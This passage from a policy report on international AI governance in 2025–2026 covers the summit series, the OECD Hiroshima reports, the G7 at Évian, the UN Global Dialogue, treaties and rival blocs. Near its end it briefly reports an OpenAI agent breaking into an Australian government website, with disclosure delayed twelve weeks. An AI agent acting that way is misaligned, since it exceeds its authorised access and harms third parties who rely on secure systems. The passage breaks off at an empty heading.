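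Regular review and permanent staff help governments continue work after the leaders who started it leave office. FATF's staff can schedule the next evaluation whether or not national leaders are interested. The nuclear summits relied much more on Obama, and their work slowed when leaders stopped meeting. NTI's latest assessment, *Russia and United States Retreat from Nuclear Security* (2026), also found 12 countries doing more, so others can make progress without the largest powers, although they cannot secure the material that Russia and the United States hold.

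These conditions may be partly a result of success. Governments that already take a problem seriously are more willing to pay for staff and let foreigners inspect their work. Giving a new agreement a secretariat would not necessarily make its members care about it. There are also too few cases to tell how much each condition contributed.

### Where AI differs

Nuclear material is a poor analogy for frontier AI because it is physical and scarce. Inspectors can weigh uranium and watch it leave a country. If a developer deleted a copy of a model's weights, an inspector could not be sure that it was the only one. Many countries also gave up uranium they had little use for, whereas frontier models are among their developers' most valuable products. A government might hand over fuel from a state-run reactor, but most frontier developers are private companies, so it would need their agreement or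 a law before it could hand over their models.

Private ownership is less of a problem in the other two cases, FATF and the Basel Committee, since most banks are private too. Both bodies deal with governments, which then regulate the banks. But bank supervisors can usually inspect a bank's books and restrict its business, and most governments have no comparable power over a foreign AI developer.

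FATF's main source of pressure would also be hard to copy. It works best on countries that need foreign banks more than foreign banks need them. In AI, the conduct of the United States and China matters most, and few other countries are able to cut themselves off from both. Belfield's proposal to deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules would impose a real penalty, but it would be hardest to use against the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

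The Basel Committee's standards depend on decades of data about how banks lose money and a ratio that supervisors can calculate. Governments have no comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, and the thresholds planned at Seoul never appeared. Britain's argument for delaying its bank capital rules is also a warning, because Anthropic made a similar one when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

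Speed may be the biggest difference. Nearly seven years after the committee finished Basel III, fewer than half its members had put the final standards fully into effect. An AI standard that became law today after a similar delay would have been written before ChatGPT existed.

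## Can a summit that changes host each time coordinate policy?

The AI summits can coordinate policy only while successive hosts want similar things. Britain and South Korea did, and their two summits produced company promises due at the third. France and India had other priorities, and the series had no permanent staff or members to keep the earlier work going. Reformers have proposed a fixed core group and a small secretariat, but by December 2026 governments had adopted little of their plan.

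### How the series runs

The host picks the theme, invites the guests and has the final say over what its summit produces. No charter defines who belongs to the series, how often it meets or how to settle disputes over the text. In the original version of their memo, published a week before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues describe how attendance has varied. Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to send ministers to Bletchley, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second day. Seoul kept that format, but the leaders met by video. France then planned for more than 90 countries.

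Countries become hosts just as informally. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, expressed interest in hosting while attending the Paris summit. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), Swiss officials then worked closely with India on a plan, secured the funding and left the final decision to be made at the New Delhi summit a few weeks later.

This looseness has advantages. A president who can shape a summit around national priorities has more reason to spend money and political effort on it. As Velasco and colleagues point out, a high-profile host also helps negotiators get promises from the other participants. A permanent office with a fixed agenda might attract only junior ministers.

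Each new host has no duty to follow up on the previous summit. Nobody in the series has the job of checking whether governments or companies kept earlier promises, so outside groups such as The Midas Project graded the Seoul commitments. An early draft of the Paris statement might have changed this. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the draft included a commitment to "clear monitoring" of progress on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version, the signatories only "note" those commitments.

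### From safety to action to impact

Britain kept the Bletchley agenda narrow. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary by AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, the organisers wanted to strengthen the science of frontier risk, give companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks, and build cooperation on risks that cross borders. South Korea kept these aims and added innovation and inclusivity.

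CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* explains that France's new name for the summit signalled a move from safety to "action", which mostly meant adopting AI, and that President Macron wanted to convey optimism. He announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the European Commission's president then announced a €200 billion investment fund for Europe. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that participants hastily organised presentations in hotels around Paris about the companies' safety frameworks, and that the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room.

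India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on development and inclusion. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* observes that each summit so far has reflected the character of its host.

The change of host is only part of the explanation. France had chosen the new name and broader programme before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so it did not need American pressure to widen the agenda. But the new administration's hostility to regulation would have been a problem for any host, even one with a permanent secretariat. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others in AI safety underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

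### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris statement, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated these objections five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

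Some observers doubted that these reasons fully explained the refusal. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied following Washington and said the decision was about Britain's national interest. PYMNTS, a business news site, cited a British government source who was concerned about specific language that Britain could not amend. That suggests Britain objected to something in the text, whereas its official reasons were about what the text lacked.

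The United States gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The best evidence of its views is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He objected to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would foster AI development instead of strangling it.

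The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* says that during negotiations the American delegation objected to references to existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity), environmental impact and a role for the UN. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had made leaving these out a condition. The final statement omits existential risk but discusses AI's energy use and supports the UN's planned dialogue. If the reports are right, the Americans got one of their three demands and still did not sign. MLex reported that negotiators also cut a reference to the work of the network of safety institutes, though it is unclear who wanted that.

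A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so it probably objected in Paris to the text's content rather than to signing summit declarations in general.

### Was frontier risk crowded out?

Critics of the new agenda think the summits gave up their unique focus on the most capable AI systems. The G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all discuss AI and jobs, or AI and development, but none of them was dedicated to those systems when Velasco and colleagues wrote their memo. Leaders have only a day or two together, so each new theme takes time from the original one.

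Yoshua Bengio said in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) that leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "greater focus and urgency". Transformer's *Leaked*, which published a draft of the Paris statement, quotes the campaigner Andrea Miotti calling it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk".

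Some defenders preferred the new priorities. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for rejecting European-style precaution. Rebecca Finlay, head of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, instead told Axios she was confident that important safety discussions were taking place in Paris, whatever the official documents contained, because the right people had come from around the world.

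A third defence concerns countries without frontier developers. Their governments can do little to stop a foreign company from losing control of a model, but they can widen access to computing power or insist that public services work in local languages. A meeting about frontier risk alone gives them little to decide and invites the complaint that a few rich countries are making decisions for everyone else. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a May 2026 workshop where participants from five regions asked for more attention to biometric surveillance, data taken without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water. They also credited the New Delhi summit with including organisations from the Global South in a way that earlier summits had not.

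These countries have a stake in frontier risk, even if they lack leverage over the developers. A broader agenda does attract more governments, as its defenders say, but hosts could have broadened it without dropping frontier risk. At Seoul, ministers covered innovation, inclusivity and biological weapons in a single statement.

The Paris summit also failed to satisfy people worried about AI's present harms. Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of those harms "notably muted", and a critic quoted by MLex said the summit had "completely ignored" them. Promoting AI seems to have crowded out both kinds of concern.

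### What did the summits cause?

The International AI Safety Report is the clearest result of the summit series. Governments launched it at Bletchley, more than two years before the UN appointed its own scientific panel.

The summits also deserve much of the credit for the Seoul commitments. Some companies might have written safety frameworks anyway, but it is hard to think of another meeting in 2024 that would have got American, Chinese, Korean and Emirati developers to sign the same text. The EU's code of practice later built on those commitments, although the EU would have needed a code in any case.

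The safety institutes are a mixed case. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with inspiring the institutes, including those in Britain and the United States. Britain already had its Frontier AI Taskforce before Bletchley, so the summit probably gave the taskforce a bigger role and a reason to act quickly. Other countries then had a model to copy. The leaders at Seoul agreed to cooperate on safety science six months before the institutes formed their network.

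Much else would probably have happened without the series. The EU was negotiating its AI Act before Bletchley, and China had already issued its rules for generative AI. The UN's panel and dialogue came from the Global Digital Compact. The Paris summit may have affected when Macron announced €109 billion of investment more than whether companies would spend it, since investors don't usually commit that much because of a two-day meeting.

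Velasco and colleagues also write that the summits strengthened safety teams inside AI companies. This is plausible, but they give no examples, and one of the memo's main authors, Henry de Zoete, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and co-led its negotiations for Seoul.

All the clear successes date from the first two summits. This may be because a narrow agenda gets more done, but it may also be because the early hosts took the easy steps first and had a more cooperative American government to work with. The New Delhi initiatives are too recent to judge.

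### Two tracks and a small secretariat

The February 2025 memo had 30 authors, including Robert Trager of Oxford, Bengio, two Google DeepMind staff members and several Chinese researchers, though not all of them agreed with every recommendation. It recommended keeping the series focused on advanced AI without excluding everyone else. The table compares its proposals with the position in December 2026.

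| Proposal | How it would work | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two tracks | A core group of countries negotiates on advanced AI, with leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. A wider group discusses AI in the public interest. | Not adopted |
| Durable secretariat | A small team stays on from one summit to the next and works alongside the host's own staff. | Not adopted |
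| Coordinated agendas | The previous, current and next hosts plan together, and a committee of core countries keeps a multi-year roadmap. | Informal cooperation between hosts |
| Choosing hosts | Core countries vote on bids two years ahead, and regions take turns. | Hosts named through 2028, but no core group to vote |
| Technical meetings | Ministers and experts meet between annual summits to review the science and progress on earlier promises. | Not adopted |
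| Links with the UN and the safety institutes | Organisers align schedules and share information. | Some informal contact with the UN |

Under the memo's timetable, governments would choose the next three hosts and start building the secretariat within six months, and settle the rules on participation within a year. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the series was still informal and again called for most of the same reforms. They argued that growing public engagement should not displace sustained work on frontier AI.

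Hosts now cooperate more. India helped Switzerland prepare, the United Arab Emirates will co-chair in Geneva before hosting in 2028, and in October the Swiss president called India a key partner for the summit, according to the Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). This resembles the memo's three-host arrangement, but no shared roadmap binds any of the hosts to continue work on frontier risk.

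The core group would be the hardest part to agree on. The memo suggests 16 possible members, including the United States, China, India and the EU. None are from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile all attended the Bletchley summit. Switzerland is not on the list either. Since only core members could host, a strict reading of the proposal would have ruled out Geneva, even though the memo also recommends neutral venues.

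Setting up a secretariat raises a similar problem. The OECD has the staff to run one, but China is not a member and might not trust it. Velasco and colleagues accept that political will matters more than design, and governments have so far shown little will to give up control of their own summits.

Ó hÉigeartaigh would rather handle frontier safety outside the summits. He argued after Paris that one meeting on extreme risks, economic growth and social harms would produce weak results on all three. He proposed separate channels for security risks, starting with British and American cooperation on testing and expanding to allies, while a country such as Singapore helped build understanding with China. He thought the United States would accept a narrow focus on the most advanced models more readily than broad regulation.

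The choice between these plans depends on how much the work needs heads of government. Technical staff can test models together without them, as the safety institutes have shown. But companies made their promises at a summit that leaders attended, and a separate expert channel might struggle to get similar ones.

### What Switzerland plans for Geneva

The Swiss government's two priorities for the Geneva summit are AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Neither mentions frontier AI, but the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework leaves room for new developments. The government wants partnerships and joint approaches that last beyond the summit. It also has national motives, which the Swiss Federal Council said in 2025 include strengthening Switzerland's position as a centre of research and innovation.

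Rösti's department leads the preparations with the foreign and economic ministries, and Fabiola Gianotti coordinates the work. In September, Rösti was confident of success despite a budget that Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) called rather small. Sponsors may help pay the estimated cost of six million francs, but the Swiss Federal Council has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or political outcomes.

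Rösti does not seem to want Geneva to produce extensive global rules. He supports international governance of AI if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). But in his July speech at the UN's Global Dialogue, he also said he wanted governance to work in practice and developing countries to take part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

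Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, is more ambitious. His *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026) calls for an international basis for handling extreme AI risks, like those that exist for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. He also wants common standards and independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute could do for AI what the country's Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards. Members of every parliamentary group backed a motion asking for this kind of ambition and funding for it. The government hesitated at first, Andrey writes, but now recommends that parliament accept the motion.

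His position is compatible with Rösti's if "minimal" means a few rules for the most dangerous models, but not if it means that governments should only exchange views. It is unclear from the official priorities which Rösti means.

Researchers and civil society groups have their own requests for the summit. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), based on a roundtable and written submissions, favours open infrastructure that outsiders can audit and practical tools that remain useful after the summit. C4DT, a centre at the technical university EPFL, held an official preparatory conference in November on dependence on American and Chinese AI. Its announcement, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), cites the American export controls on frontier models earlier in the year as a reason for urgency. These preparatory events are open to researchers, businesses and civil society, so they are not the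 regular technical meetings between governments that Velasco and colleagues proposed.

Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop wanted funding for travel and help with visas, so that groups from poorer countries could attend. They also asked for a public register listing every summit commitment with a named owner and a deadline, along with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. Swiss officials, who co-hosted the workshop, said they were considering how to give the summits more continuity without duplicating the UN's work.

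A register would be the easiest of these reforms to start. Switzerland could publish one in Geneva without a treaty, a core group or much money, and anyone could then see which promises were overdue. But the United Arab Emirates, as host in 2028, and every later host would have to agree to keep it up to date.

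## What can the standing international bodies do that the summits cannot?

Standing international bodies can question AI companies every year, keep a project going after its sponsors lose interest, and in one case bind governments by treaty. The AI summits have done none of these things. The European Commission can enforce the EU's own law, but no international body outside the EU can make a developer test a frontier model or hold back its release.

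| Body | Members | Staff | Powers | Work on frontier risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | None of its own | Political pressure | Code of conduct in 2023; requests to finance and cyber officials in 2026 |
| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Permanent | Publishes data, reports and recommendations | Collects companies' reports on how they follow the G7 code |
| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | UN officials | Discussion only | General debate on safety |
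| Council of Europe AI convention | Countries that ratify it | Permanent | Legal duties for those countries | General duty to manage AI risks; nothing specific to frontier models |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Headquarters in Shanghai; not fully operational in November 2026 | Functions include harmonising standards | None yet |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories in June 2026 | US State Department | Non-binding declaration; some grants | None; it deals with supply chains |

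### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct lists 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI, in areas such as risk assessment and incident reporting. The G7 has no staff to check whether developers take these actions, so it asked the OECD to find a way to monitor them. The OECD produced the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that opened in February 2025. It publishes the answers and invites companies to update them every year, which nobody does for the Seoul commitments.

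Twenty organisations took part in the first round of reporting, which the OECD published in April 2025. By 4 May 2026 the total had risen only to 25, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page from the American advocacy group CAIDP. The first to report included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, 2025), so the small total covered several of the most important developers.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises what organisations reported. Developers of highly capable models described capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical markers such as watermarks. Several said that filling in the reporting form had been useful in itself because it made their lawyers, engineers and executives talk to each other.

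The reports are hard to compare because the OECD defined advanced AI so broadly that frontier developers answered the same questions as small teams adapting language models for one region. Participants also objected strongly to any ranking because it could penalise honesty. They have a point, since a company that admitted a weakness might rank below one that hid it. But the Financial Action Task Force changed banking laws largely by naming countries that fall short, and the OECD has no similar way to pressure a company with poor safeguards.

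On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. This should make the frontier developers' answers easier to compare with each other. The new version also has questions on newer technology such as AI agents, but its main aim was to attract smaller organisations. The OECD (2026) published a list of more than 50 organisations that had promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, the online clothes shop Zalando and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list, although Anthropic had reported in the first round and could still do so again.

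Mistral's promise to write a Hiroshima report is a little awkward, because it never published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. The report is much easier to write, since the company has to describe how it handles risk but doesn't have to say what level of risk would make it stop.

Tanner and colleagues point out that G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima Process in the texts they adopted at their June 2026 summit. The OECD still kept collecting reports, with a deadline of 1 September for its next review. Much of the work on nuclear security pledges stagnated when leaders lost interest, so the OECD's persistence has some value even if the reports are thin.

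### Évian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The American export controls on Anthropic's models were three days old, so the other leaders arrived asking whether Washington could cut off their countries' access to American AI whenever it liked.

G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme as a way around the restrictions on access to advanced American AI models. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports that the partners could be countries or companies, which would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. Trump had used the phrase "trusted partners" in his June executive order. President Macron expected progress within weeks and argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment.

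The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch. By Kirton's count, this was only the second formal session between leaders and business representatives at a G7 summit in 52 years. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

The G7 leaders made modest requests on AI in their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks, and an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models, "as appropriate". Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a stronger pledge to share data and "impartial evaluations" of AI models, but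 that wording is not in the growth statement, where the leaders dealt with frontier AI.

One advantage of these requests over a summit declaration is that they went to named groups of officials who already meet. Central bankers also have legal powers over banks, so if they concluded that a frontier model threatened the payment system, they could make banks prepare for it, although they could not do anything to the model's developer.

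Access to the models returned through the US government. TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had chosen the partners for their cyber models themselves, would now need government approval for their partner lists. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) doubts that such controls improve safety much, because they won't fully prevent the technology from spreading, and blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

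Britain was a trusted partner, but its access to American models soon proved unreliable. In late September the White House asked the big American developers to stop giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, arguing that American authorities should check American systems first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. This account comes from the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relays reports by The Telegraph and Politico. The White House reversed its position within weeks, which Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls "a big win for the UK".

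It was a win, but Britain had only regained something it had before, and it has no legal right to keep it. The British institute is also one of the world's most experienced testers of frontier models, so a country with less to offer would probably find it harder to get the US government to change its mind.

Governments can cooperate on testing without waiting for the G7. On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Two institutes that trust each other can exchange details they would not publish. But neither government decides who may test an OpenAI model before its release.

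### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the UN Scientific Panel. Every UN member may attend. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. That is far more than have signed any AI summit declaration.

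The Dialogue's mandate, as quoted in CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss international cooperation, share good practice and hold open discussions, so that AI can support sustainable development and help close digital divides. Delegates cannot set rules or order inspections. The UN body that can legally bind all members is the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

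One of the two co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, had hoped for more than talk. He said the meeting should spark "AI's San Francisco moment", as IT-Online (2026) reports, after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. What followed was a summary by the co-chairs. In the UN version of their conclusions, they saw agreement emerging in four areas:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh it against the risks and build their own capacity.
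- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of these is about engineered pathogens, loss of control or any other danger specific to frontier models. Safety did have its own plenary in Geneva, where the Scientific Panel presented its findings on frontier risks, but the delegates did not agree on any response.

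The consultation before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, helps to explain this. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with infrastructure, skills and institutions) first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

Governments may have ranked safety lower than the other groups did because most of them can't do much about it until they have more capacity, which is a simpler explanation than that they care less. Spending on capacity supports safety if it pays for testers and incident investigators, but competes with safety if it all goes on data centres. The ranking doesn't show which the governments had in mind. The other groups' ranking should also be read with some caution, because people who write to the UN about AI are unlikely to be typical of the public.

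Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other channels for international cooperation are shrinking. Participants at the July forum described by Tanner and colleagues were more divided. Some thought it had given governments from the Global South their first real chance to shape the debate, while others found the discussion abstract.

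The Dialogue's future is also less secure than a standing body's should be. Its next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, and participants understood that its current mandate ends there. The Scientific Panel's members have three-year terms, so unless governments renew the Dialogue, the panel will still be producing evidence after the forum designed to discuss it has ended. The New York session coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, which would be a natural time to renew the Dialogue.

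### A treaty with large exemptions

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, including every EU member, but it is separate from the EU. Its AI convention shows what governments can gain by choosing a treaty over a declaration, and what they may have to leave out. Fifty-seven countries negotiated it, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, according to Invezz's *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development* (2024).

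A country that ratifies the convention accepts duties that no summit declaration imposes. It must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also assess and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their lifecycle, give people whose rights an AI system violates a way to seek a remedy, consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and report regularly to a conference of the parties.

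But the convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. Countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government can choose either to apply the convention's duties to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose.

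If a company discovered that an unreleased model could help a novice make a pathogen, the convention would probably not apply to the research. Once the company released the model, its government would have to address the risk in some way, but the text contains no threshold at which the company must stop. A human rights treaty was never likely to contain one. The drafters were thinking mainly of systems that decide who gets a benefit or whom the police watch.

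The convention enters into force after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it, and it binds only those that ratify. The United States looks unlikely to do so. Before the Évian summit, Scott (2026) reported in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* that Washington had made clear that it opposed multilateral agreements that could undermine its industrial advantage.

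### Shanghai's organisation and Washington's partnership

China and the United States are each building an international body. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes the new body as an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation and global governance, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

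Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the first to sign the agreement. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight countries that followed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement domestically, and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

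Its main functions, according to RCC, a communications body of mostly former Soviet states, are harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Its aims include safe and trustworthy AI, but the listed functions do not include testing frontier models. It could still matter for safety if 38 countries adopted a common standard for evaluating models, because developers who wanted to sell to them would have a reason to meet it.

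Participants at the July forum said the World AI Cooperation Organization was more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments, and that it had no Western members and few African ones. The complaint about commitments is fair so far, but the remark about Africa looks mistaken, because TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts ten African countries among the first signatories, about a third of the total. Speakers in the same discussion suggested that China had done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

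Pax Silica, the American partnership, aims to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Chile, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. At the same meeting, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

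The State Department plans to fund the Pax Silica partnership through three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a pilot in Panama to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by verifying their origin. But Tanner and colleagues report that several people at the forum questioned what the partnership offered its members, because it had no public roadmap. Many signatories mainly wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

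Pax Silica has no role in managing frontier risks, and the governments involved are currently working together to speed up the flow of chips. But Belfield's plan to deny chips to countries without certified AI rules would need the cooperation of roughly the same governments. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and Taiwan, which manufactures them, has endorsed the partnership's principles.

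### What the main players say they want

At the Global Dialogue, the White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke about adoption, economic growth and using AI in ways that preserve liberty. American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Washington also wants other countries to build on American companies' hardware and software, which it calls the American AI technology stack, rather than on Chinese products. The June export controls weakened that pitch, for the reason Macron gave at Évian.

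China presents its cheap, open models as a public good that can narrow global inequality. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a Fudan University report prepared for the Shanghai conference, makes the argument more fully. It calls for "equal emphasis on development and security", with the UN as the main channel and clear red lines on security. It also accuses Western governments of losing interest in safety, citing the Paris and New Delhi summits and the renaming of the British and American institutes. The accusation has some basis, although India is not Western and the British institute still tests dangerous capabilities. The report's objection to export controls and technology alliances also serves China's interests, because China is their main target.

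The EU told the Dialogue that the world needs a credible and independent scientific baseline, and warned against a race to the bottom. Its leaders also want to depend less on American technology. On 3 June the European Commission proposed new measures to support European chips and cloud computing, but at Évian its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best AI models. Europeans have reason to want both greater independence and access to the best models, since developing their own frontier model would take years.

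Many developing countries complain that a few countries and companies control the technology and write the rules, though developing countries do not have a single position. The UN Scientific Panel put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. TNW reports that an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China portrays itself as speaking for developing countries "being left behind in the AI race".

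Some of these countries are spending their own money on AI, including Brazil, which plans to invest about $4 billion over four years, according to Yao. Yao also praises Malaysia for building a "sovereign" AI system, but part of it runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Malaysia can keep running an open model whatever Beijing decides, an option Anthropic's foreign customers did not have in June, but it will still depend on a supplier for the next generation of chips.

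### Do so many overlapping bodies help?

In about six weeks in the summer of 2026, an AI ministry could have followed the G7 summit, the Pax Silica summit, the UN Dialogue, two further UN meetings in Geneva, the Shanghai conference and a series of Asia-Pacific meetings. The UN's telecommunications agency also launched a commission of about 44 heads of government and technology executives. Large countries can send a different team to each of these, but small ones have to choose and may have no say in the meetings they miss.

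The best argument for having many bodies is that willing governments can go ahead without the others. The G7 agreed on its code of conduct within a year of starting, which it could hardly have done with 193 countries negotiating. Overlap also lets some work continue when one body stalls. The Hiroshima reports continued despite the leaders' silence at Évian because the OECD was collecting them, and Britain and Canada can compare test results even when the UN is deadlocked.

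The main argument against having several bodies is forum shopping, in which a government chooses whichever body demands the least of it. A state under pressure in one forum can also point to its good standing in another. Members of the BRICS group of emerging economies made a related objection in a 2025 declaration on AI, which Yao describes as rejecting fragmentation and duplication and putting the UN at the centre. A year later China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran, all BRICS members, signed up to a new organisation in Shanghai. China can reply that the organisation follows the principles of the UN Charter and that the Secretary-General came to the ceremony, but it still adds to the number of bodies.

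Kazakhstan joined both camps within a month, Pax Silica in June and the Shanghai organisation in July. This may be sensible for a country that wants American chips and Chinese models. It also shows how little either body requires of its members, because Kazakhstan could not easily have joined both if membership meant following one side's rules.

Forum shopping is harmful only when a government uses it to escape stricter rules, and few such rules yet exist for frontier risk. The Council of Europe's convention imposes legal duties but has large exemptions, and the other bodies ask for reports, discussion or cooperation on supply chains. The United States probably would not have accepted tougher rules at the UN even without Pax Silica, because it opposes multilateral agreements of that kind. The weak promises seem to reflect mostly what the major powers want, and the large number of bodies is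 more a result of their disagreement than a cause of it.

If one group agreed on a demanding rule, such as a limit on how much help a released model may give with biological weapons, governments that disliked the limit could promote a looser standard elsewhere, and developers could claim to meet an international standard either way. The stricter group could counter this by attaching a benefit to its rule, such as access to its market, as the financial bodies have done.

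One speaker at the July forum thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. That comparison overstates the UN's position, because those institutions haven't agreed to follow it or to pursue the same goals. But the UN is the only body in the table that can bring the United States and China into the same discussions. A government that wants to negotiate a firmer agreement on frontier risk will probably have to start in a smaller group, without one of the two countries whose companies build most of the models.

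## What happens when an AI incident crosses a border?

The developer largely decides who hears about an AI incident and when. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company took twelve weeks to tell the agency that runs the site. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing them. But no AI agreement yet clearly requires the government of the country where an incident starts to warn the country it affects.

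### The two incidents

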